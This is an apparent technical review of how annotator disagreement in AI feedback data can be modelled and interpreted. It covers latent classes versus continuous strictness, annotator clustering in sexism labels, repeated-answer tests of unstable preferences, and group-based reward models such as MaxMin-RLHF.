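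The paper tested its filter on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. In one test, removing the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its original version from 63% to 67%. Filtering didn't help when both responses came from the same AI model, since attentive users then had no stronger model to favour. Every simulated user followed the same reward model when paying attention, so inattention was the only lasting difference between them. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can remove random answers when everyone wants the same thing, but it couldn't measure how often the filter would remove a minority with different values.

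## Are annotators in separate groups or spread along a scale?

Annotators vary by degree in strictness and consistency, and they may vary by degree in values too. When they do, a model with a few classes often fits almost as well as one with a continuous scale, so its good fit is weak evidence that annotators belong to separate groups.

### How a few classes imitate a continuous trait

Suppose annotators rate texts for harm, and their ratings differ systematically only because some are stricter than others. A factor model writes annotator $i$'s rating of text $j$ as

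$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average rating, $f_i$ is the annotator's strictness (with a variance of 1), $\lambda_j$ is how strongly strictness affects ratings of that text, and $e_{ij}$ is an independent error. Ratings of two texts are related because both depend on strictness, and their covariance is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$.

A latent profile model is a mixture model for the same kind of data. Each class has its own average rating for each text, and members of a class differ only by independent errors. With two equally large classes whose averages on text $j$ differ by $d_j$, the covariance between texts $j$ and $k$ is $d_jd_k/4$. Setting $d_j = 2\lambda_j$ reproduces every covariance in the factor model. For example, if strictness affects three texts with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the covariances are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Two classes that are 1.6,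 1.2 and 1.0 apart on those texts have the same covariances, so an analyst who looked only at correlations could not tell one scale from two groups. Bartholomew, and later Molenaar and von Eye, established the general result that a latent profile model with $m+1$ classes can match the covariances of any model with $m$ factors.

The likelihood uses the whole distribution of answers, which contains more information. According to *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011), two normal classes fitted to data from one normally distributed factor get the variances right but underestimate the covariances, because people in the same class still differ in strictness. If an analyst cuts a normally distributed trait at its median, the difference between the two halves accounts for only 64% of the variance. The rest remains within the halves, where the model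 allows no correlation. The best cuts into three, four and five classes account for 81%, 88% and 92% of the variance, so each added class brings the model closer to the continuous scale, but by a smaller amount.

With yes-or-no labels, a model with a few separate groups can fit exactly as well as one with a continuous scale. Lindsay, Clogg and Grego (1991) studied a Rasch model in which strictness has only a few possible levels and the difficulty of each text is the same for everyone. They showed that $(J+1)/2$ levels, rounded up, will usually fit the labels for $J$ texts as well as any continuous distribution, so 20 texts need 11 levels. Formann (1995), in *Linear Logistic Latent Class Analysis and the Rasch Model*, explains that the total scores put only a limited number of constraints on the distribution of the trait, which is why three classes were enough in the earlier example of five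 borderline texts. Haertel (1990), in *Continuous and Discrete Latent Structure Models for Item Response Data*, gives conditions under which even a two-class model agrees with a continuous-trait model, and illustrates the relation with answers to the Law School Admission Test.

### Classes that differ only in level

Classes cut from a single scale have a recognisable pattern. The table shows how often three classes with strictness levels of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 would label three texts harmful under the Rasch model.

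| Text | Lenient class | Middle class | Strict class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (difficulty −1) | 38% | 73% | 92% |
| Borderline (difficulty 0) | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Mild (difficulty 1) | 8% | 27% | 62% |

The strict class labels every text more often than the middle class, which labels every text more often than the lenient class, so a plot of each class's labeling rates across the three texts would show lines that never cross. One number per annotator would describe these differences just as well as three classes named "permissive", "moderate" and "protective".

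The analyst should check for crossing in the label rates rather than in the difficulties that a mixture Rasch model estimates. In the earlier privacy example, the estimated difficulties crossed, but strict annotators labelled both texts more often than lenient ones did, as expected if annotators differ along a single scale.

Profiles that don't cross are also consistent with separate groups. If half the annotators had received strict guidelines and the other half lenient ones, there would be two real groups whose profiles wouldn't cross. Uncrossed profiles are evidence that the classes differ mainly in level, but they don't show whether there are gaps between the levels.

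Crossed profiles don't prove that there are groups either. Sterba and colleagues simulated people whose development varied continuously and then fitted models with classes. When people differed only in their starting level, the best model by BIC had three classes, with curves stacked one above the other. When they also differed in their rate of change, the best model had five classes, some with crossing curves. When they differed in how much their curves bent as well, it had six classes that looked like qualitatively different kinds of development. All 22 published studies of externalising behaviour (such as aggression) in their survey included crossing or similarly distinct curves, which continuous differences could also have produced.

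Rijmen and De Boeck (2005), in *A Relation Between a Between-Item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch Model*, found a similar relation for tests that measure several continuous traits, with each question depending on one trait. The model for such tests is formally equivalent to a continuous mixture of Rasch classes, and in simulations the relation also held with as few as two classes. Suppose annotators vary continuously in how strict they are about insults and, separately, about privacy. Two classes fitted to their labels could look like a community that cares about insults and another that cares about privacy.

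Classes also summarize people less well when they differ along several continuous dimensions. In Sterba and colleagues' simulations with continuous measurements, the classes misestimated how much people varied by an average of 2% with one dimension, 15% with two and 32% with three. A few clusters may therefore describe a single dimension such as strictness well, but a complicated set of values badly.

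### Three clusters in judgments of sexism

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) clustered annotators and trained a separate language model on the labels from each cluster. They used EXIST 2024, a collection of tweets each labelled sexist or not by six people. The English part has 3,260 tweets and 348 annotators, who labelled about 57 tweets each. They ran k-means on three features of each annotator: the share of tweets the annotator labelled sexist (the YES rate), how often the annotator agreed with the majority, and the entropy of the annotator's labels, which measures how evenly the labels were split between yes and no. Three clusters had the best silhouette score, 0.43.

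| English cluster | Annotators | Mean YES rate | Standard deviation of YES rate | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 87% |
| 2 | 224 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 3 | 49 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 72% |

The clusters overlap in strictness. A YES rate of 0.50 is within one standard deviation of the mean of both Cluster 2 and Cluster 3. The silhouette score of 0.43 isn't evidence of gaps either. If annotators were spread evenly along a line and divided into three equal parts, the score would be about 0.59. Scores tend to be lower when people differ in more than one way, so the comparison is rough, but 0.43 is not unusually high for data without groups.

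For the 390 Spanish annotators, the silhouette score was higher for two clusters (0.465) than for three (0.349). The researchers still used three, partly to match the English design. They also objected that one of the two clusters combined people with YES rates from 7% to 89%. Using three clusters reduced the average distance between an annotator's YES rate and their cluster's mean from 0.099 to 0.059. This is a sensible reason to divide a scale into three parts if a few models must represent a range of annotators, but it isn't evidence that the scale has gaps.

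Strictness also counts more than once in the features. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, entropy depends only on the YES rate, and it is the same for an annotator who labels 20% of tweets sexist as for one who labels 80%. Including it bends the line of YES rates into an arch, with lenient annotators at one end, strict ones at the other and those near 50% at the top. This may make k-means more likely to separate a low, a middle and a high cluster.

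Agreement with the majority also depends on strictness. Excluding ties, the majority called about 39% of tweets in the English test set sexist. An annotator who calls 64% of the same tweets sexist must disagree with the majority on at least 25% of them, even if they rank the tweets as everyone else does. Members of Cluster 3 disagreed with the majority on an average of 28% of tweets. Ties and differences between sets of tweets could shift the 25% minimum by several points, but strictness alone could plausibly explain most of the cluster's disagreement.

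When Mohammadi and colleagues removed the YES rate and clustered on the other two features, the three English clusters stayed fairly similar, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.71 (1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance). The index for the Spanish clusters was only 0.14. A likely reason is that Spanish YES rates centre near 50%, so strict and lenient annotators can have the same entropy. Most English annotators have YES rates below 50%, so their entropy still reflects much of their strictness.

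The best evidence for the clusters comes from tweets and annotators that the researchers kept out of training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three English models based on GPT-4.1 mini labelled 21%, 43% and 65% of these tweets sexist, within about one percentage point of their clusters' averages. The differences are systematic enough for a model to learn and apply to new tweets. But if annotators were spread along a continuous scale and divided into three groups, models trained on those groups would also learn three levels of strictness. To show that a cluster has a different idea of sexism, researchers would have to find that its model predicts its members' labels better than another cluster's model could after a change of threshold.

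Two other results fit the strictness interpretation. When the researchers balanced the yes and no labels in one model's training data, its average error in matching the clusters' YES rates rose from 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, using only tweets on which the clusters disagreed. The Cluster 1 model then labelled 1.5% of tweets sexist, and the Cluster 3 model labelled 95.3%. If the clusters had disagreed mainly about *which* tweets were sexist, each would have said yes to some of the disputed tweets and no to others, so one-sided answers would have fitted the training data poorly. This second result is only suggestive, because direct preference optimisation tends to exaggerate differences.

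A more direct test would be to look for reversals, meaning tweets that lenient annotators call sexist and strict ones do not. These should be uncommon if everyone uses the same scale. The data limit this test because only 30% of the English tweets have annotators from all three clusters. Many tweets also have only one annotator from Cluster 1 or Cluster 3, and a single reversal could easily be a mistake.

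The same features could also hide real groups. One annotator might object mainly to crude insults and another to claims about women's proper role. If both labelled 44% of tweets sexist and agreed with the majority equally often, k-means would put them in the same cluster. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that separate features for each topic might reveal perspectives that their features merge. The clusters seem mostly to divide a range of strictness, and the study leaves open whether annotators also form groups with different ideas of sexism.

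### Perceiving severity and using the scale

A strict rating can come from how someone sees a text or how they use the rating scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a study from Google, give each rater a separate function for each of these. If item $i$ has severity $V_i$, rater $j$ perceives it as $f_j(V_i)$, and gives it a score of at least $k$ with probability

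$$P(S_{ij} \ge k) = M_{jk}\big(f_j(V_i)\big).$$

Here $f_j$ describes perception and $M_{jk}$ describes how the rater turns it into scores. Scores alone reveal only the combination of the two, just as choices reveal only the product of consistency and taste. A person who finds a text very harmful but avoids the ends of the scale may give the same score as someone who finds it moderately harmful.

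Mishra and colleagues therefore measure how well scores track severity overall. They use a yes-or-no reference $U$ for whether an item is a violation, taken either from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the other members of the crowd. A responsive rater should meet two conditions:

$$P(U=1 \mid S=s_1) \ge P(U=1 \mid S=s_2) \quad \text{when } s_1 > s_2,$$

$$P(S \ge s \mid U=1) \ge P(S \ge s \mid U=0).$$

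The first condition means items with higher scores are more likely to be violations. The second means violations tend to get higher scores than acceptable items. An annotator who gives mild violations a 3 and serious ones a 4 can meet both conditions while being very strict, but one who picks scores at random won't separate violations from acceptable items.

The measures don't fully separate responsiveness from scale use. The measure for the first condition reaches its maximum only when a rater uses the scale in a balanced way, so a strict rater who uses just the top two scores is at a disadvantage even if they order every item correctly.

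A more serious difficulty for detecting value groups is that the model assumes severity is a single dimension that pushes every rater's judgment in the same direction. A rater who considers blasphemy worse than violence would look unresponsive in a crowd that thinks the opposite. Mishra and colleagues interpret low values on both measures as a sign that the rater's perception doesn't match the reference, an interpretation that depends on which reference the analyst chose. They also propose using the measures to select raters, but a developer who kept only raters responsive by the crowd's standard could remove people who rank harms differently.

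### When strictness is itself a value

Two people can see a text the same way and still have good reasons to label it differently. Suppose one annotator thinks missing a sexist tweet is three times as bad as wrongly labelling an innocent one. That annotator should label a tweet sexist whenever they think the probability is above 25%. An annotator with the opposite priorities should do so only above 75%. The two would differ only in how strictly they label, but the cause would be a disagreement about which error is worse.

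A real example comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental-health questions from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. One criterion was whether the response made the AI's limitations clear. Expert C gave 92% of responses a 2, while Expert A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. In interviews, C reported giving high scores only when a response included an explicit statement that it came from an AI and not a professional. A considered it enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. These are different standards for how AI should behave. A general habit of giving low scores would not explain the disagreement well, because the average gap between A and C was 1.69 points on this criterion but between 0.41 and 0.73 on six of the other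 seven.

Some statistics make the raters' rankings look more opposed than they were. When A gave a 4 for clarity about limitations, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to nearly everything. The criterion also had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that some raters scored responses low when others scored them high. But a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any response above another.

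The interviews took place after the ratings, so the experts may partly have been rationalising their ratings. Each expert also rated each response only once. Three experts are too few to show whether psychiatrists in general form groups, because any three people can look like three schools of thought.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found signs of different thresholds in HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. On posts that some annotators called hateful and others called offensive, the researchers compared the highlights of pairs who chose different labels. In 58% of these pairs, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators seem to have noticed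 the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. However, highlights overlapped about as much between annotators who chose the same label, and with three annotators per post, the researchers could not rule out noise.

Instead of assigning annotators to classes, an analyst can give each one their own numbers. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this for eight mental-health clinicians who rated possible answers to 57 ambiguous questions about triage and documentation, on a scale from 0 to 100. They turned the ratings into comparisons and modelled the probability that annotator $a$ prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ as

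$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the quality of an answer, $\alpha_a$ is the annotator's slope and $\gamma_a$ is their offset. The slope works like the consistency factor in the previous section. Lamparth and colleagues assume that some experts are legitimately stricter than others, and don't treat this variation as error.

However, the offset in this formula can't measure strictness in the ordinary sense, because a clinician who rated every answer 20 points lower would produce the same comparisons. If two answers are equally good and the offset is 0.5, the formula gives a 62% chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ and the same chance of preferring $j$ to $i$, which is impossible unless the order of the two answers matters. An offset makes more sense in a model of yes-or-no labels, where it can represent how readily each annotator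 uses the label. The analyst could then see whether annotators' offsets bunch together or spread out, without assuming that groups exist.

### How often psychological differences are categorical

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to test whether people differ by type or by degree. One common procedure uses three measurements that should each distinguish the suspected groups, such as strictness about insults, stereotypes and threats. The analyst sorts people by the first measurement, divides them into slices and calculates the covariance between the other two within each slice.

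Suppose two groups differ by 2 on every measurement, and the measurements are unrelated within each group. A slice with people from only one group has a covariance of 0. A slice with equal numbers from both has a covariance of 1, so the covariance peaks where the groups mix. If there is one continuous trait instead, the covariance curve should be roughly flat. Newer studies simulate both categorical and continuous data that resemble the real measurements, then use an index to measure which simulated curve is closer to the real one.

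Early results favoured types, including those of nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles and found that 38.9% were categorical, but the rate was much lower in recent work.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) then analysed 317 findings from studies that used the comparison index. Findings of continuous differences outnumbered categorical ones by five to one. Mental disorders were no more likely to be categorical than normal variation, which included personality and response styles. Studies that used the index were 4.88 times as likely to find continuous differences as studies that didn't, after adjusting for the subject. Haslam and colleagues infer that many of the older categorical findings were spurious.

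Taxometric methods also have weaknesses. Skewed measurements can make the curve rise at one end, as a small group would. Comparing the results with simulated data reduces this problem, but only if the simulation is realistic. The standard procedures test for two groups, so they are poorly suited to finding three or four. They can also miss groups that differ only slightly, or groups within which answers are strongly correlated. Some findings of a continuous scale may therefore reflect missed groups, and the higher rate of such findings in newer studies doesn't by itself prove that the older studies were wrong.

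The five-to-one ratio is still a reason to doubt that a cluster of strict annotators represents a distinct type of person. It is less informative about opinions on contested subjects, where political parties, religions and professional training can give people whole sets of views.

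## Can feedback data tell lasting disagreement from unstable answers?

When we ask whether annotators form groups or spread along a scale, we assume that each has a position. But some would answer differently if asked again, and some may have no opinion. Repeated answers from the same people can show, within limits, how much of the disagreement is of this kind, which anonymous forced choices can't.

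### What an even split can hide

Saravanan and colleagues model one comparison at a time. On each occasion, annotator $i$ prefers response $A$, prefers $B$ or has no preference, perhaps because the two seem equally good. Let $m_i$ be the annotator's probability of preferring $A$ minus their probability of preferring $B$, and let $a_i$ be their probability of having no preference. Three numbers describe the population. The average preference $\mu$ is the mean of $m_i$, persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance of $m_i$ across annotators, and the share of hidden non-answers $\alpha$ is the mean of $a_i$.

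If the form forces a choice, and people with no preference in effect toss a fair coin, then $A$ receives a share $(1+\mu)/2$ of the choices. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. An even split means that $\mu = 0$, which fits all three of the possibilities listed in the first section:

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Contradict themselves when asked twice | Would abstain if allowed |
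|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Uneven splits are almost as ambiguous. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a given $\mu$ is compatible with every combination of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ that satisfies $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$. If 70% of choices go to $A$, then $\mu = 0.4$, and persistent disagreement $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84. A larger sample doesn't help, because all these populations produce anonymous data with the same distribution.

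Annotators with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin. If 40% of annotators have no preference and always pick the longer response, that response wins 70% of the choices even when the other 60% are evenly divided. Asking again wouldn't expose the habit, because the same people would pick the longer response again, but giving them an option to abstain might.

### Comparing people with themselves

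Write a choice of $A$ as $+1$ and a choice of $B$ as $-1$. Two answers $Y$ and $Y'$ differ exactly when their product is $-1$, so the probability that they differ is $(1-\mathbb{E}[YY'])/2$. For two different people, the expected product is $\mu^2$. For one person answering twice, it is the average of $m_i^2$, which equals $\mu^2+\tau$. Therefore

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

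If two people give different answers 50% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time, persistent disagreement is twice the difference, or 0.6. With 100 people answering one question twice, the margin of error would be about 0.16 either way. The same formula holds for averages over many questions, so a dataset with only a few annotators per question can still give a useful overall figure.

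A value of 0.6 doesn't show how many groups there are. It could come from two equal camps whose members pick their favourite 89% of the time, or from a population in which 30% always pick $A$, 30% always pick $B$ and 40% choose at random. Asking everyone four times would help distinguish these cases, because 6% of people would split their answers two against two in the first population and 15% in the second. Letting people abstain would then help show whether the random choosers have no preference or one that keeps changing.

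Low persistent disagreement doesn't rule out groups either. Suppose half of annotators value $A$ at 1 more than $B$, and the other half value $B$ at 1 more than $A$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person picks their favourite 73% of the time and contradicts themselves on 39% of repeats. Persistent disagreement is then only 0.21, even though the two groups have opposite preferences that never change. An analyst who dismissed such answers as noise would miss both groups.

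The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lasting tendencies are fixed. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose everyone chose at random the first time, then remembered and copied their answer on 60% of repeats and chose at random again on the rest. People would contradict themselves 20% of the time, and the estimate would again be 0.6, even though there was no lasting disagreement. A temporary mood also raises the estimate if it lasts through both answers. Real changes of mind between sessions lower it.

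Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that feedback may not record genuine preferences. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, and suggest leaving at least 20 other items before each repeat and, where possible, using a separate session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations adds \$250 to a budget of \$5,000. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to notice someone who answers at random but not to rank annotators finely. If an annotator's true self-agreement rate is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats will often be off by 9 percentage points or more.

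Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on data simulated from their own model. They created three kinds of question, with high persistent disagreement, many hidden non-answers, or little of either, and made the anonymous choices match across all three. A rule that used only those choices did little better than guessing. They could identify the questions with persistent disagreement from repeats and those with many non-answers from abstentions, but they needed both to separate all three kinds reliably.

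### Linking different answers from one person

Annotators' identities can also be used without repeating questions. With anonymous data, standard estimators can't recover how much rewards vary between people, as discussed in the first section.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* repairs this with pairs of answers to different questions from the same person. The method trains a model $J$ to predict the probability of both answers together, then applies the model as if the two questions were identical. Let $J_1$ be the predicted probability that one person would pick $A$ both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they would pick $A$ and then $B$. The variance of the reward difference is approximately

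$$V \approx \frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar d)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average reward difference and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The numerator is the variance between people in the probability of picking $A$, and the denominator converts it into units of reward.

In the example with $\tau = 0.6$, $J_1$ is 0.4 and $J_2$ is 0.1. The numerator is 0.15, the slope at zero is 0.25, and the estimated variance is 2.4. If the population consists of two camps that pick their favourite 89% of the time, the true variance is about 4.3. The formula underestimates the variance because it treats the logistic curve as a straight line, although the curve flattens towards its ends. It is more accurate when people differ less.

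This method is cheaper than collecting repeated answers because no annotator has to answer a question twice. But it requires a stronger assumption, that $J$ generalises to pairs of identical questions even though its training data may contain none. It can also misclassify a passing mood as a lasting preference if both answers come from one sitting.

Rankings are another way to link answers. According to Saravanan and colleagues, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) showed that two-way comparisons are not enough to identify differing preferences in their setting, but that richer feedback can make identification possible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a similar result that requires rankings of three or more responses.

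Suppose half of annotators rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$, and the other half rank them $C$, $B$, $A$. With one anonymous comparison per person, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everybody ranked at random. Full rankings show the difference, because only two of the six possible orders occur. But a single round of rankings can't show whether the disagreement lasts, because the results would look the same if each annotator switched between those two orders from day to day.

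Absolute judgments supply information that comparisons lack. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each response a mean reward and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Adding two labels per response, one for whether its reward passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold, makes it possible to determine both. If 84% of judgments put a response above a threshold of 0 and 16% put it above a threshold of 1, its mean in the model must be 0.5 and its standard deviation 0.5.

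This spread combines lasting disagreement with momentary variation without separating them. The method also assumes that everyone applies the same thresholds. If human annotators supplied the labels, differences in strictness would widen the estimated spread even when everyone judged the response equally good. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues used labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges instead of collecting new human labels.

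### People who answer without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues begin with Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A related idea is that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

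To look for unstable answers in feedback data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were.

Neither percentage measures how often people change their minds. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same response. In the others, the person may have thought one response was better. The size of the problem in PRISM is also unclear, because a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 55%. That rate hardly changed when the researchers required identical prompts, which would make sense if most of these pairs compared different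 responses.

The strictest test used prompts, responses and AI models that were all identical. This left 44 inconsistent cases, with an average gap of 35 points, which Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
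| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes are a share of inconsistent answers, not of all answers. Without the number of identical items that people scored consistently, the table can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

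The classification also depends on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about its content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges unsurprisingly fell into that category. Some of the variation may come from the slider, which showed no numbers, or from the quality of what the person had just rated. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved political or moral content, which is more relevant to value clusters. The researchers classified three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine, but four cases are far too few to show whether people's answers about values are stable.

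### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The PluriHarms figure of 36% needs even more care, because the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first prompt was about how a school records and shares grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Across the four pairs, people scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher about 106 times. These cases seem to make up nearly half of the 240 "inconsistencies", although a careful annotator might be expected to score the prompts this way.

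The other three pairs are a better test, since the researchers considered the two prompts in each equivalent. In 29% of these observations, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore alarms, and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

Annotators shared some of this sensitivity to wording. As a group, they rated the first reactor prompt worse than the second, with averages of 80 and 65. A shared reaction to wording doesn't create persistent disagreement between people, but a researcher who assigned the two prompts to different annotators could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in strictness.

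### Are consistent annotators really harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio, calculated without repeated answers. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that person rated. They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. However, someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 will have a lower ratio than someone who carefully separates trivial privacy questions from dangerous ones.

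Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency tends towards permissive judgments. The scale's upper limit could produce at least part of this pattern.

Suppose one annotator rates three prompts on a theme 50, 70 and 90, and three harmless prompts 5 each. A stricter annotator sees everything the same way but adds 30 points to each rating, on a scale that stops at 100. The stricter ratings are 80, 100 and 100 on the theme and 35 for each harmless prompt. The ratio of the variance within the theme to the variance across all six ratings is 0.28 for the first annotator and 0.12 for the stricter one. The stricter annotator therefore looks more than twice as consistent, although neither answered at random. Without the ceiling, the stricter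 annotator would have rated the third theme prompt 120, and the two ratios would be equal.

Random answering could contribute too. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50. Many of the prompts the researchers describe had average ratings well above 50, so random answers would make a person look lenient on those prompts even if they weren't. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a test of either explanation. One check would be to repeat the analysis on only the prompts with average ratings near the middle of the scale, where strict annotators have room to vary and random answers don't shift the mean much.

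The effect on majority labels also calls for caution. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips when only the less inconsistent half voted and 11 when only the more inconsistent half did, but they don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. They also don't report how many labels would flip if they divided the annotators at random.

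A group that rates prompts 13 points higher will push many borderline cases above 50, whether or not its ratings are more reliable. If the ratio partly measures strictness, the filter leaves a stricter group and may remove people who are consistently and deliberately lenient. The researchers say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Their statistical model gives another reason not to treat inconsistency as a fixed trait. Demographics and other background variables explained very little of the variance in the ratio. Differences between themes made up about half of the remaining variance, and differences between annotators only about a tenth. The ratios also varied continuously across annotators, with no separate cluster of unreliable ones.

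### Lasting differences that may not be about values

Even ideal repeat answers, unaffected by memory or mood, only separate lasting differences from temporary ones, and strictness can be a lasting difference. In the earlier example of five borderline texts, where strictness was spread evenly across annotators, two people would disagree about a text half the time, and one person would contradict themselves a third of the time. Persistent disagreement would be 0.33, even though the annotators form no groups and agree about which texts are worse.

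Annotators can also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If a user describes a frightening diagnosis, and one response explains the treatment options while the other offers comfort, these two annotators will disagree every time they see the pair. Repeating the comparison would show the largest possible persistent disagreement, even though both annotators might want the same response if they were the patient.

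This is a failure of measurement invariance, since the question doesn't measure the same thing for both people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect it, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give very stable answers. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing for differential item functioning, which means checking whether people who are alike on the quality being measured still answer a question differently. If people want different things, a developer might personalise the model, but if they understand the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

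The two causes can overlap, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they want support from an AI system. A follow-up should ask the two annotators which response they would rather receive, not which contains more information, because people who want different things can still agree on the second question. If the annotators now agree, they probably differed over the word. If they still disagree when asked again on another day, they probably want different things.

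## What evidence supports the annotator groups reported in alignment research?

Several alignment methods sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations in which the researchers created the groups. A few studies report groups among real annotators, but they usually compare the groups' reward models with a single simple one, so a better single model might do as well. The best evidence that groups of annotators differ comes from research that defined the groups in advance, using surveys of people's values.

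### Groups that the researchers created

MaxMin-RLHF made the mixture approach popular in alignment. Chakraborty and colleagues cluster people into two groups, a number they set in advance. They tested the method on the 60 simulated users described earlier and on a constructed set of preferences about film reviews, in which 80% came from a rule that favours positive reviews and 20% from a rule that favours short ones. Each experiment compares MaxMin-RLHF with a single reward model trained on the mixed data. For one pair of equally large groups, the single model led to win rates over the original language model of 56% and 52%, while MaxMin-RLHF achieved 57.5% and 60%. Two reward models can therefore help when there are two groups. To argue that real annotators form groups, they cite research on differences between demographic groups, but such differences could be small shifts in the average.

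Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, extend MaxMin-RLHF and assume that the developer already knows everyone's group. They repeated the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority nearly as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the data. In their own method, they write the reward parameters of group $u$ as $\theta_u = Bw_u$, where $B$ describes traits that all groups share and $w_u$ is how much the group weighs each trait. This formula would work equally well if every person had their own weights, so limiting the weights to a few sets is an assumption of the method.

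Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, programmed 60 simulated raters to favour concise, detailed or technical answers, with 20 raters in each group. They described each rater by a measure of length and the average embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) of the answers the rater preferred. They then ran k-means with two to six clusters, without considering a single group, and kept three, which had the best silhouette score.

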